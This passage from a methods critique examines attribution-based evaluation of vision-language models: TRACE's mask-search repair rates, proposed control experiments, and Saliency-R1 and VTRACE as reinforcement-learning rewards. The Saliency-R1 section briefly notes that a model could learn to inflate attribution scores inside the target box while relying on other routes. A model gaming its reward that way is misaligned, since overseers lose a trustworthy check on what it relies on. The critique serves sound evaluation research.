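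TRACE tests only one mask at the end, but chooses it from up to 160 candidates by how likely each makes the right answer. If one random mask in 50 led to the right answer, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 160 random masks did, which is also TRACE's repair rate on LLaVA-1.5. This shows that a high repair rate is possible even if very few masks work, though it doesn't explain how TRACE found its masks, because its search isn't purely random.

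The results would also be much easier to interpret with separate repair rates for wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. TRACE's masks hide 84% of the regions, so when a model has wrongly detected a snowboard, masking may change the answer to "no" simply because so little of the image is left. Correcting a missed spoon is a harder and more informative test, because the mask has to leave enough of the spoon visible.

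The most useful control would reverse the experiment. It would take questions that the model answers correctly, make the wrong answer the target, and search for a mask with the same number of regions and attempts. If TRACE could make 95% of right answers wrong, repairing 95% of wrong ones would mainly show that yes-or-no answers are easy to flip. If it could do so for only 20%, the repairs would be much better evidence that the model had the right information and that something in the picture had interfered with it.

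Neither Chen and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report this control. The closest published result suggests that making correct answers wrong may not be hard. On ordinary POPE questions, most of which such models answer correctly, the greedy search has a deletion area of 0.37 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, meaning that the probability of the model's answer averaged only 0.37 as the regions the search ranked highest were removed. Since each question has two possible answers, the other answer must often have been more probable.

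A control that takes less compute is to try 160 random ten-region masks on each wrong answer and keep the best. It is better to test a proposed cause, such as the fork, on new pictures. If forks interfere with recognizing spoons, removing them should help there too, without another search.

### Training on attribution maps

Saliency-R1, the training method of Gong and colleagues, rewards a model for relying on the part of the picture that people consider relevant. They collected 8,080 questions, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. The alignment score is the share of the map that falls inside the box:

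alignment = Σ scores inside the box / Σ scores in the whole image.

The map traces information from the image through the written reasoning to the answer by multiplying the attention weights along each route, much as VTRACE multiplies its links.

Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response gets 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for the required format and up to 1 for alignment. Two correct, well-formatted responses with alignment scores of 0.7 and 0.3 get 2.7 and 2.3, so the algorithm favours the first. Scoring the alignment of eight responses per question would take far too long with a search method such as EAGLE.

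They report improvements in faithfulness, interpretability and task performance for Qwen2.5-VL. A higher alignment score alone would be unsurprising, since the training rewards it directly. A model could also learn to increase the attribution scores inside the box while still getting its information by routes the map doesn't capture. A map that is part of the reward is therefore a poor check on the result, and a removal test would be more independent.

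Yuan and colleagues also used VTRACE in reinforcement learning, and the average score rose from 63.99 to 65.27, a small gain of 1.28 points. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, a score of 64% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so distinguishing such a gain from chance takes several thousand questions and preferably repeated training runs.

Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the model relies more on the picture, because training can also improve its reasoning or its guesses from the wording of the question. One way to check is to measure accuracy with the relevant region hidden, before and after training. Suppose accuracy with the full picture rises from 64% to 65%. If accuracy with the region hidden also rises, from 50% to 51%, the model has improved without depending more on that region. If it instead falls to 40%, the model has come to depend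 more on the region.

The comparison also needs a model that went through the same training without the attribution reward. For Saliency-R1, a third version could be trained with boxes in random places. If that version improved just as much on the benchmarks, the gain wouldn't come from directing the model to the right evidence.
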